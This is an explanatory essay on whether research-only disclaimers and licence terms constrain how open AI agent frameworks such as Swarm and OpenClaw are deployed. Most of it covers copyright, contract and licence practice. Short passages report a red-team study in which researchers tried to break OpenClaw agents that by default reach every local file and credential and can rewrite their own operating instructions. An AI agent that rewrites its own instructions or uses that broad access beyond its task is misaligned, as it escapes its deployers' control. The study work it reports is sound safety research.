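# Do research-only disclaimers constrain how open AI agent frameworks are deployed?

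## What a research-only disclaimer is and whom it addresses

A research-only disclaimer is a software publisher's statement that a tool is for research, experiment or prototyping and not for production, which means real work involving actual customers, data or money. Publishers of open-source AI software often attach these disclaimers, in phrases such as "research prototype" or "not production-ready". The disclaimers address deployers, the people and organisations that put the software to use. Deployers can use open-source software without asking or telling the publisher, so it is unclear whether the disclaimers have any effect. This matters for agent frameworks because they act on the computers and accounts of the people who run them.

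### What an agent framework does

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent framework is software that connects the model to tools, memory and other programs so that it can carry out tasks. The core of a framework can be small. Swarm, which OpenAI released in October 2024, runs a loop, according to OpenAI documentation reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. The program gets a reply from the model, runs any functions the model requested, adds the results to the conversation, switches to another agent if the model has handed the task over, and repeats until a reply contains no requests. Unless the developer sets a limit, the loop can repeat any number of times.

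The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard described an everyday use of OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source framework, in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* in early 2026. Béchard installed the framework, chose Anthropic's Claude as the model, connected it to WhatsApp and Telegram, and forwarded some voice memos that needed transcribing. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it, ran it on the memos and saved the text to a document on the desktop.

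To do that small favour, the agent needed to read messages, fetch a program from the internet, run it and write files. It had much more access than that. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave twenty researchers two weeks to try to break a set of OpenClaw agents, reports that OpenClaw on a personal machine can by default reach every local file, credential and service. The framework also prompts the model to work through a checklist every thirty minutes, even if nobody has asked for anything, and the agent can rewrite the files that hold its own operating instructions. The permissions that let an agent install a transcriber also let it install something harmful, which is a fair reason for a publisher to warn people against using an unfinished agent.

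Companies publish many open agent frameworks. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied 15 leading open-source frameworks in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*. The oldest, LangChain, dates from October 2022. Microsoft publishes three of the 15, and OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face publish one each. By March 2026 the 15 had 808,042 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a public bookmark), and 12,594 people had contributed code. On average, 38.8% of a framework's contributors name an employer in their profile, so the readers of a notice in one of these repositories include a fair number of professional engineers.

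None of these figures measures deployments. Zhang and colleagues warn that stars follow hype. For example, AutoGPT, an early framework that went viral in April 2023, gained 111,967 stars in one month but has had fewer than nine code contributors for every thousand stars. GitHub does not publish who runs the code on real work, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what a disclaimer has prevented.

### Five carriers

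The wording of disclaimers is much the same everywhere, but its force depends on the document that carries it.

The most familiar place for a research-only disclaimer is the README, the file shown on the front page of a code repository. A boxed warning in the original README of OpenAI's *Swarm* described the framework as experimental and "not intended to be used in production". OpenAI therefore said it would offer no official support and would not review bug reports or proposed changes. OpenAI researcher Shyamal Anadkat wrote more casually on X, "Think of it more like a cookbook," as quoted in Campus Technology's *New OpenAI Swarm Framework Offers Experimental Tool for Multi-Agent AI Networks* (2024). Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* documentation has a similar notice containing the words "research prototype".

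Only people who open the repository page see the README. A developer can install Swarm with a single command without reading it, and someone who receives the framework inside another product has even less reason to. Others find Swarm through third-party lists. Ecosyste.ms records dozens of lists that include Swarm, three of them with "production" in their names. A deployer who ignores the warning loses only the support that OpenAI had already declined to give.

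A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its abilities, limits and proper uses. Many also list out-of-scope uses. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with descriptions, lists "Any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, as out of scope. OpenAI's researchers said that CLIP's accuracy varied so much with the categories a user chose that deploying it without testing it for the specific task could cause harm. The Hugging Face page for this version of CLIP showed 6,420,782 downloads in one month of 2026. That number includes downloads for research and automated fetches, so it does not measure violations, though probably not all of the downloads were for research. Sample code for loading the model appears above the card on the same page, so a developer can copy it without scrolling down to the card.

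Even people who read the card can be confused by it. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, a beginner noted that OpenAI had released CLIP under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, while the card put all deployment out of scope. The reply was that the licence permits commercial use and that OpenAI merely had not assessed commercial applications. OpenAI's own wording was stronger, calling untested deployment in any use case "currently potentially harmful". A later visitor asked again, "So bottom line, can we use CLIP for commercial purpose or not?" The first reply was right as a matter of copyright. A disclaimer in a README, documentation or model card is a caveat, meaning that it is outside the licence, so a deployer who disregards it has not broken the licence.

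A research-only limit becomes a use restriction when the publisher writes it into the licence. Under Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025), which covers a research model for computer code, users may not employ the material "for any uses other than Noncommercial Research Uses". They accept by clicking a button or by using the model, so the clause can bind people who never read it. Anyone who passes the model on must do so under the same terms. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Disputes go to the courts of California. NVIDIA's Software and Model Evaluation License allows use "only for internal test and evaluation purposes, without use in production". Such clauses give the publisher a right to act on a breach, but the publisher has to find out about it first, and a downloaded copy has no mechanism for reporting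 one.

Hosted services do not have that difficulty, because the software runs on the provider's machines and the provider can watch usage and close accounts. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to evaluation and testing and forbid use "for commercial or production purposes". The likely readers are the customer's legal or purchasing staff. But Google can waive the rule in writing, and it has lifted it for a long list of previews, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them through its agent platform. A testing-only limit can also separate free use from paid use. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *“Request More” (+4,000 credits) option on build.nvidia.com*, a company representative said that a trial covers any prototyping, research or testing, with no time limit, but that moving an application to production requires a paid licence.

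The last carrier is a label that the law prescribes. In the United States, companies that sell diagnostic tests must normally supply detailed labelling. The Food and Drug Administration's *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2022) exempts a product still in the laboratory research phase if every label bears the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The regulator wrote the sentence and the manufacturer prints it. Laboratory staff read it, but the patients whose samples are tested generally do not.

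Unlike the others, this label can have legal consequences for the seller. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) states that printing the words does not exempt a product. If advertising, sales calls or technical support show that the manufacturer intends the product for patients, the product is misbranded and adulterated under federal law. The label therefore warns the laboratory and also commits the seller to marketing the product only for research. Publishers of agent frameworks make no comparable commitment by writing "research prototype" in a README.

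### Why the licence allows what the README advises against

OpenAI released Swarm under the MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms. This permissive licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software for almost any purpose, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. It therefore permits the production use that OpenAI advised against in another file. Most agent frameworks have permissive licences, MIT or Apache-2.0, so publishers who want to discourage production use usually do so with a caveat rather than through the licence.

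The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences qualify as open source, publishes the standard definition of the term. The sixth criterion in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars licences that restrict use in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The annotation gives the reason: "We want commercial users to join our community, not feel excluded from it." A publisher who writes "research only" into the licence can still make the code public, but cannot call it open source under this definition.

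In a note on export law, the Open Source Initiative says a licence may remind users of legal restrictions but may not incorporate them. A caveat in a README is consistent with this rule because it informs users without imposing any terms. The Open Source Definition also rules out licences that depend on an explicit act of assent, such as clicking "I accept", which is what a publisher would most want if it meant to hold a deployer to a promise.

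The free-software tradition reaches the same conclusion from its four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it and to change it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) says that bans on commercial or harmful uses obviously contradict these freedoms. Some AI publishers accept the contradiction and choose responsible AI licences (RAILs), which allow open sharing but forbid specified harmful uses.

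Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, doubt that a separate policy can bind deployers where a permissive licence does not. They studied AI models rather than agent frameworks, but the licences are the same. They read the Apache licence as leaving no room for a limit stated elsewhere, because it grants broad rights to use the work, requires no acceptance and lists all the conditions for redistribution. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce linked terms that the user had no real notice of, and the publisher of a downloadable model can seldom monitor what others do with it.

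Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but doesn't mention it in their model cards or licences.

Publishers sometimes blur the difference between a disclaimer and a licence term. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech generator, under the MIT licence. In the model card (VibeVoice Community keeps a copy), Microsoft limits the model to research and describes it as "not intended or licensed" for several uses, including voice impersonation without consent. The MIT licence contains no such exclusions. A careful reader could interpret "not intended or licensed" as a binding term or as a mistake, and would probably need legal advice to decide which.

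A research-only caveat can accompany a permissive licence without strictly contradicting it. The licence settles what a deployer may do without infringing copyright, while the caveat gives the publisher's opinion on whether doing it would be wise, which can still change what people do.

### What it would mean to constrain a deployment

The word "constrain" can stand for four separate effects, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

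- *Stopping*: a deployer who would have put the framework into production does not.
- *Delaying*: the deployer waits, perhaps for a security review, perhaps for a version that the publisher will support. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK, which it calls "production-ready". A team that heeded the first warning and waited would have lost about five months.
- *Confining*: the deployment goes ahead within limits, such as a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from everything else), fewer permissions, or a person who approves each action.
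- *Shifting responsibility*: the deployment goes ahead unchanged, but someone else answers for the harm if it fails.

Each of these calls for a comparison with what the deployer would have done without the notice. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, confined every agent to its own isolated virtual machine, but they were trying to provoke failures and had reason enough to isolate the agents anyway. They also knowingly set aside OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which several people should not share an agent. Their sandboxing is therefore not evidence that a notice leads anyone to confine an agent.

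Responsibility is the easiest of the four to transfer, at least on paper, because a publisher only has to write a sentence. Meta's licence makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using its material, and Microsoft leaves authentication and security to developers who build on its framework. Such terms may have no effect on deployment.

There are three views of what research-only disclaimers achieve. The first is that they constrain almost nobody, since people who want the software take it and no one checks how they use it. The second is that they work through organisations, whose lawyers and security reviewers treat a disclaimer as a reason to refuse a tool, demand safeguards or settle in advance who is responsible for a failure. The third is that a disclaimer matters only to the extent that the publisher's marketing, support and products built on the tool are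 consistent with it.

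## The view that disclaimers constrain almost nobody

The argument for this view is that a disclaimer can change a deployment only if several conditions hold. The deployer's copy of the framework must still include the notice, and the deployer must see it, believe it, think it covers their deployment, and expect to lose something by ignoring it. If any of these conditions fails, the deployer does what they would have done anyway.

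### How the losses multiply

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people deploy a framework whose README calls it a research prototype. If 60% see the notice, half of those think it applies to them, and 40% of those act on it, the notice constrains 120 people, or 12% of deployers, even though none of the three rates is very low. If the publisher made the notice so large that everyone saw it, and the other two rates stayed the same, it would still constrain only 20%.

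Even 12% is a high estimate, because it assumes that every copy still has the notice. If a quarter of the deployers got the framework from a source that had dropped the notice, the figure falls to 9%. Some of the 120 would also have waited or built a sandbox without it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often people deploying agent frameworks heed research-only disclaimers, but there are reasons to expect that few do. "Research prototype" describes the software and not the deployer, so a team running a pilot with fifty customers can sincerely think of itself as prototyping. Developers also see cautious notices on plenty of software that works well, and may come to read them as modesty. People who repackage a framework, or who keep using it after the publisher has archived the original, have no duty to keep the README, so the disclaimer can get lost.

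The weakest part of the case that disclaimers constrain deployment is probably the idea that ignoring one has consequences. Swarm's users, for instance, had no support to lose. If a warning is accurate, deployers who ignore it may suffer an outage or a leaked password, but the software causes that harm, and they would have faced it with or without the notice. Often the harm falls on their customers instead.

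### When a coding agent does the installing

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in plain words, then writes code, runs commands and installs packages by itself. Someone who asks one for a tool to answer support emails may get an agent framework as part of the result and never open its repository.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper on how software projects come to rely on outside packages, describes the choices an engineer faces: whether to use an outside package at all, which one, which version, and whether something already installed would work. Each choice is a chance to notice a warning on the repository page. The paper cites earlier research showing that these choices are error-prone, especially when developers delegate them to coding agents. Packages also install their own dependencies, so a product can include a framework that no person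 or agent chose directly.

*YUL* (2026) gave two coding agents programming tasks across six package ecosystems, ran each task three times, and counted how often the agents declared a stale version of a package. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 did so in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). The latest version number is about the easiest fact to look up about a package, so an agent that misses it this often probably doesn't look for a paragraph on production readiness either. That is an inference, since the experiment did not test whether agents read warnings.

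An agent that picks an old release can also pick an old tool. If a publisher adds a warning later, or replaces a prototype with a supported product as OpenAI did with Swarm, agents may keep installing the original.

According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents follow the installation instructions in documentation without questioning package names, sources or versions. An agent that reads a README for its commands could also pass the disclaimer on to its user, and more people might then see it than on the repository page. How often agents do this is an open question, and it could change with a model's next release.

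A built-in check had much more effect than published information. The *YUL* experimenters added their own system, which, unlike a README, blocks stale declarations. With it, the agents ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of the 54 stale DeepSeek runs.

### Whether a publisher could enforce the terms

Even deployers who read the terms may find little in them to fear. Henderson and Lemley (2024), a Princeton computer scientist and a Stanford law professor, make the fullest legal argument for this in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They conclude that many licences restricting the use of downloadable models are probably unenforceable under US law.

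Their first reason is that copyright may not cover a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Someone who breaks the terms of a copyright licence loses its permission and becomes an infringer, but nobody needs permission to copy weights that copyright doesn't cover. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look a lot like a procedure.

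One objection is that courts protect machine code, which is also a string of numbers produced by a computer. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas model weights are not a translation of any such text. This difference seems real, but their argument is still a prediction about what judges will decide.

Developers can fall back on contract law, but Henderson and Lemley point out that contracts, unlike IP rights, don't bind everyone. They require an agreement. US courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages. But users regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing, and people who download those copies haven't agreed to the original terms.

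Even a valid contract can be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Research-only terms are less vulnerable to this challenge than some others. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on building competing models are the most likely to fail. A rule against commercial use resembles a demand that commercial users pay. Courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 ruling on a database sold for non-commercial use, would almost certainly uphold such a rule against the main form of this challenge, though the federal appeals court in New York might not.

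It is also unclear what a publisher could win, since damages are hard to calculate for something given away free. The federal anti-hacking statute is not much help either. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the statute merely by misusing what they find there.

Publishers' behaviour is consistent with this view. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model publisher that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, although Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence forbids harassment, had become a common tool for making sexual images of people without their consent. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley suggest that companies which train models on other people's websites, sometimes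 against those sites' terms, have reason to avoid a court ruling on how binding such terms are. They don't think legal costs explain the lack of lawsuits.

The claim that AI companies never sue their users is out of date. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had breached its terms of service by using its chatbot Grok to create child sexual abuse material. The company is seeking damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the case as one of the first of its kind.

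The lawsuit offers little help to the publisher of a downloadable framework, though. Grok is a hosted service, so xAI can monitor its users, and it told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. The defendant was easy to find because he was already facing criminal charges. xAI also had its own reasons to sue. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it is a defendant in several courts, including in a London case on whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

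Other breaches seem to have gone without a lawsuit, even where the provider could count them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities, against its terms of service, but it does not appear to have sued them. No publisher of downloadable weights appears to have sued a user for breaking a use restriction either.

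### Jacobsen v. Katzer and the protection of code

This argument about weights doesn't carry over neatly to agent frameworks, because frameworks are code and copyright protects code. Henderson and Lemley accept that the software used to run a model is probably copyrightable. They set it aside because a user can run the same weights with different software. With a framework, the code is the thing the deployer wants. (The protection may thin out as publishers let AI write more of their code, given the Copyright Office's insistence on human authors.)

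A US appeals court has also held that open-source conditions can be enforced. Robert Jacobsen had released model-railway software under the Artistic License, which let others copy, change and distribute it on certain conditions. Matthew Katzer copied and modified some of the files without describing the changes or including the licence information, according to a summary of *Jacobsen v. Katzer* by Stanford University's internet law centre (Stanford CIS, 2008). The trial judge refused to order him to stop, reasoning that the licence was so broad that Katzer had at most broken a contract.

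The appeal depended on whether the licence terms were conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. The appeals court found that Jacobsen's terms were conditions and sent the case back. The legal blog Filewrapper explains that the court relied partly on the licence's wording, which granted rights "provided that" the user met the terms. California contract law treats that phrase as conditional.

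The practical gain was that publishers who use public licences can ask a court for an injunction against infringement, as Creative Commons' *THE "IP" Court Supports Enforceability of CC Licenses* (2008) pointed out. For software that costs nothing, an order to stop is usually much more useful than damages.

A publisher who made "research only" a condition of a framework's licence would therefore have a strong legal claim against anyone who broke it. Henderson and Lemley give a nearly identical example, in which a developer who releases code for non-commercial use can sue a competitor who breaks the limit. There is some doubt about how far this extends, because US courts require a link between the condition and a right that copyright confers, such as copying or modifying. A clause about what a deployer does with a running program is further from copying than Jacobsen's conditions were, and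 a judge might treat it as a promise rather than a condition.

### What a caveat does in law

The ruling protects licence terms, and a README caveat is usually not one. The warning on Swarm is neither a condition nor a covenant, so a company that put Swarm into production and kept the MIT licence's notices infringed no copyright and broke no contractual promise. OpenAI could argue that the README shows what the licence was meant to cover, but that would be hard to reconcile with the licence's wording, which lets people deal in the software "without restriction".

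Research-only limits do reach the courts when two identifiable companies have agreed to them. In November 2025 the legal publisher Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi, alleging that Alexi had broken a licence to use Fastcase's case-law database "for internal research purposes only". According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*, Fastcase interprets those words in its complaint as covering Alexi's staff attorneys when they prepared memoranda for clients, so "research" there included paid work. If the term can be that broad in a negotiated agreement, deployers have a lot of room to interpret a README that uses "research" without defining it.

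A disclaimer may still have legal consequences for the deployer. If an agent leaks a customer's records, the customer could sue the deployer for negligence and cite the disclaimer in the README as evidence that the deployer had fair warning. That might make ignoring the disclaimer more expensive. But it gives the publisher no right to stop the deployment, and the risk of a lawsuit only deters deployers who consider it in advance.

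The MIT licence has a different kind of disclaimer, which covers warranties and liability. US commercial law can read unwritten promises into a sale, such as that goods are of ordinary quality and suit the buyer's known purpose. The licence rules these out by providing the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for claims or damages arising from its use. Apache-2.0 has similar terms, and makes users responsible for deciding whether using the software is appropriate. Such clauses generally leave the loss with the deployer, though courts may refuse to apply them in some cases, such as gross negligence.

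This warranty disclaimer normally stays with the code because it sits in the file that people must keep when they copy the software, while the README warning can disappear at the first repackaging. But it doesn't distinguish research from production or show whether software is ready to deploy. A mature library that runs inside thousands of commercial products has the same MIT disclaimer, word for word, as a prototype that someone finished last night. For a publisher whose main worry is being sued, the licence already provides most of the protection, and the research-only caveat adds fairly little.

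### Whether unenforced terms still influence people

The main reply is that people follow rules nobody enforces. Henderson and Lemley themselves say that terms can serve as a signal, and that corporate users may comply to avoid a long lawsuit even if they would probably win. They cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts the law wouldn't enforce. Machine-learning researchers have called it "stealing" to train on another company's model outputs against its terms, and one reportedly left a job at Google over the practice.

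Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it applies to a README disclaimer. Fear of a lawsuit from the publisher gives a company no reason to follow a caveat outside the licence. People feel bound by terms they have agreed to, and nobody agrees to a README. Those who do comply are also likely to be careful people who would have tested the software and limited its permissions anyway. Henderson and Lemley similarly say that the terms of use for AI models may discourage good-faith research while doing little to impede bad actors.

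That leaves deployers who heed a warning simply because they believe it. An engineer who reads that a framework has no authentication may add some without thinking about the law. Sceptics have no good reason to deny that this happens, and can only claim that such engineers are few.

The claim also depends on whether one counts deployers or the people whose data and money are at risk. A hobbyist and a bank each count as one deployer. If the 120 people in the invented example include the bank's engineers, a notice that constrains 12% of deployers could protect a much larger share of the people at risk.

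## The view that disclaimers work through organisations

A bank, unlike a hobbyist, has staff who review the terms of software before anyone uses it. An engineer at a large company usually can't adopt an agent framework alone. If one reviewer takes the publisher's warning seriously, the company may refuse or restrict the framework, even if the engineer never read the README.

### How a company vets a framework

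For *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer*, Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30 US specialists in open-source licensing, mostly trained lawyers, and interviewed 16 of them. Some mid-sized and large companies have an open source programme office, a team that helps engineers use outside code properly. The interviewees described three steps for checking outside code: find the outside components in a product, establish each component's licence and how the product will use it, and apply the company's policy. Of the 30 respondents, 21 used scanning tools. One lawyer considered the tools essential for the first step, partly essential for the second and not really relevant to the third.

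Company policy is often a traffic-light list of licences. Engineers use the list to settle routine cases themselves and to see when they need to call a lawyer.

Suppose an engineer at an insurer wants to build a claims assistant on OpenAI's Swarm. The company's licence scanner finds the package and reports the MIT licence, which almost any company approves in advance, so the engineer goes ahead and the legal team never hears about it. The scanner could miss OpenAI's warning against production use because the warning is in the README, and licence scanners mainly match code and licence texts against databases. Some tools can also search for terms that a company considers problematic, such as "not for production", but one former in-house lawyer warned that such searches can be "really noisy".

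The caveat is more likely to have an effect in a security review. The reviewer wants to know which accounts the agent can reach, who maintains the code and who will fix a vulnerability. To answer the last two questions, the reviewer will probably open the repository page, where OpenAI said it would not support Swarm or review bug reports. That may worry a security team more than the word "experimental". The reviewer can then refuse the framework, allow it in a sandbox with few permissions, or approve it. However, licence checks and security checks often run on separate tools, so what one team learns may not reach the other. The head of one programme office told the researchers that a single scan for both "would be beautiful".

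A specific caveat helps a reviewer more than a general one. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often consist of broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or failures behind them. The label "research prototype" similarly gives a reviewer a reason to be wary but nothing to check. Engineers who read that a framework has no authentication, however, know what they have to build.

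Lawyers might also consider a caveat when they interpret a licence. Few US courts have ruled on open-source terms, so the lawyers in Wintersgill's study relied on FAQs, mailing lists and developers' statements on GitHub to learn what a licence was supposed to allow. Some steered clients away from grey areas even when the client had a strong legal argument. A lawyer this cautious who read Swarm's README could well advise against production use, although the MIT licence permits it. This is probably the best reason to think a caveat can influence a company without binding it.

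Review is harder for AI models than for ordinary code. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and other AI artifacts that major organisations had labelled with permissive licences on Hugging Face. Only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 included the licence text. Without that text, a reviewer must rely on the licence label in the header of the Hugging Face model card. Software can read the header without processing the list of out-of-scope uses further down the card, but a person who opens the card to check the licence may notice the list.

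### Whether labels have led companies to refuse tools

Licence terms disrupt projects. In Wintersgill and colleagues' survey, 18 of the 30 respondents had seen improper use of licensed software stall an organisation's development or release. Eight said the software had to be re-engineered, and six reported shipping delays. Fear of a court judgment explains only part of this, since respondents described litigation as rare. Several talked about reputation, and one said that companies known for flouting open-source licences have trouble recruiting engineers.

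The survey probably makes companies look more diligent than they are, because the people who responded work on compliance. The researchers collected 724 email addresses at top US law firms, but no lawyer from those firms completed the survey. Even so, respondents described violations as common, and one said very small companies were "flying by the seat of their pants" because they couldn't afford compliance work. The questions were also about licences, so the answers cannot show how often a README caveat stalls a deployment.

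The clearest case of an AI tool losing users over its terms is Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. Until 2026, Google released Gemma under its own licence, which restricted some uses and which Google could change at will. According to VentureBeat, legal reviews and compliance concerns pushed many corporate teams towards models from Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen family instead. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache-2.0 and, in its announcement, *Gemma 4*, attributed the change to feedback from developers. VentureBeat names no companies and gives no numbers, but a publisher doesn't normally drop its own licence unless the licence is causing it problems.

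Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen bans uses such as automated decisions that affect a person's rights, but the policy is missing from the licences and model cards. Companies that switched from Gemma to Qwen may therefore have moved from restrictions their lawyers could see to ones they couldn't. Their reviewers seem to have reacted more to where the publisher put the limits than to what the limits were. The teams also switched models rather than give up their projects. Teams would probably also replace an agent framework that had an awkward licence, since there are many permissively licensed alternatives.

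### Putting the limits into the licence

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that publishers should put their limits in a licence, where company lawyers will look. It points out that outsiders cannot enforce a company's ethical guidelines and that legislation lags behind technology, while a licence gives a norm some legal backing at once. The paper expects companies to do most of the enforcement themselves, because organisations that deploy high-risk AI have strict legal reviews and want to avoid expensive lawsuits.

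They also showed how to turn a technical caveat into a licence term. IBM had published fact sheets describing the weaknesses of several of its models. One model forecast the weather using data from the northeastern United States and did badly elsewhere, so the researchers drafted a clause forbidding its use outside that region. For a model that recognised objects in images but struggled in poor light, they drafted a ban on security and surveillance uses. Anyone sublicensing that model would also have to display its limitations prominently in their own terms. A similar clause for an agent framework might forbid connecting an agent to customers' accounts unless a person approves each payment, which a lawyer could apply much more easily than the label "research prototype".

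Vague terms are less useful. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues say that most users can probably convince themselves that they comply. "Research only" is less vague, but a company can still interpret it very broadly.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, studied what happened after publishers began using licences with behavioural-use clauses. They interviewed four developers who had released AI projects under these licences, sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction, and counted licences on Hugging Face. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while fewer covered medical or military uses. OpenRAIL licences add only such restrictions, which users must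 pass on with the work. Other varieties also limit the work to research.

RAILs grew from 1% of licensed model repositories in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, when 41,700 repositories used them. McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives, so the total is not a count of publishers who weighed up the risks. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, were the most common type of model under RAILs. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

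McDuff and colleagues wanted publishers to pick from a standard set of clauses, because a mass of slightly different licences would confuse people. Corporate lawyers also prefer standard terms. One of Wintersgill's interviewees said that even an innocuous licence needs more vetting if nobody has seen it before. Unlike the MIT licence, an unfamiliar licence gets a lawyer's attention, but the lawyer may tell the engineers to use something else.

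The licences' share of models has since fallen. In a follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff and three colleagues found RAILs on 12.1% of models in 2025 and open-source licences on 61.5%. If the percentages refer to the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, the number of RAIL models had roughly doubled while their share had halved. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had customised licences with use restrictions. Some publishers have dropped the restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, put them in the licence for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

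There is still some demand for binding research-only terms. McDuff's group put a free licence generator online in March 2024, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Research-only was the most popular type, and nearly half of the licences covered source code, so publishers of agent frameworks could use one too.

### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists the uses a developer forbids, and may be part of a licence or a service's terms. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation or disinformation and 26 banned harassment or abuse, but only eight restricted medical advice and seven restricted weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 prohibitions, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute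 in Abu Dhabi had six.

Some publishers of research models have no such policy. Klyman suggests this is because binding restrictions could deter researchers who want to attack a model to find its faults. EleutherAI, a research group, released its GPT-NeoX-20B model under Apache-2.0 and wrote in the model card that it did not intend the model to be deployed as is. A caveat like this suits a publisher who wants to discourage businesses from deploying a model but still let outsiders test it freely.

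Klyman found barriers to enforcement even where a model doesn't run on the user's own computer. Cloud companies that host other developers' models have their own policies, and there was little evidence that they also enforced each developer's rules. Developers disclosed little about any enforcement, and Google reported that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

Klyman nevertheless argues that an unenforced policy can encourage responsible use. Like Henderson and Lemley, Klyman expects companies to comply because of the legal risk, and adds that most users do not want to generate forbidden content. Klyman is more doubtful that a policy changes the average individual's behaviour, and criticises developers for using policies to shift responsibility onto users who may be unable to bear it. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to indemnify Meta against third-party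 claims arising from their use of the models.

An individual may never notice a research-only clause, but a company's lawyer will, and may ask who would cover the loss if an agent emptied the wrong account. The company might then buy a supported product or have a person check the agent's actions. A caveat in a README could prompt the same question, and an engineer under pressure to ship could quote the caveat to a manager.

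### Whether disclaimers make early release possible

A disclaimer could be valuable even if no deployer obeyed it, because the publisher may be unwilling to release the software without one. McDuff and colleagues write that researchers who cannot afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between releasing their work with no restrictions and not releasing it. Contractor and colleagues present licensing as a less extreme alternative to limited release, which OpenAI chose in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

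A README caveat takes even less effort to write. It lets a publisher share unfinished code without promising to maintain it, and lets a company's researchers publish work that its product teams would not approve. If customers or regulators began to treat every public prototype as a product, some publishers would presumably keep their prototypes private. Outside researchers would then have fewer tools to study and would probably find fewer security flaws before commercial versions appeared.

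The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. McDuff's four interviewees had all released their work, and their accounts don't show what they would have done without a restrictive licence. Since the licence already covers most of the legal risk, a publisher who deleted the disclaimer would mainly lose an excuse for not answering bug reports and some protection for its reputation. A publisher who can write "research prototype" may also feel less pressure to fix known problems before release.

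### Whether careful organisations would have been careful anyway

The main objection to the organisational view is selection. The companies that read disclaimers are the ones with programme offices, lawyers and security teams, and they would probably have confined an agent with access to customer records even without a warning in the README. If so, the disclaimer did not cause the caution. Klyman's point that most users aren't bad actors has the same problem, because people with no interest in generating forbidden content would have behaved the same way without a policy.

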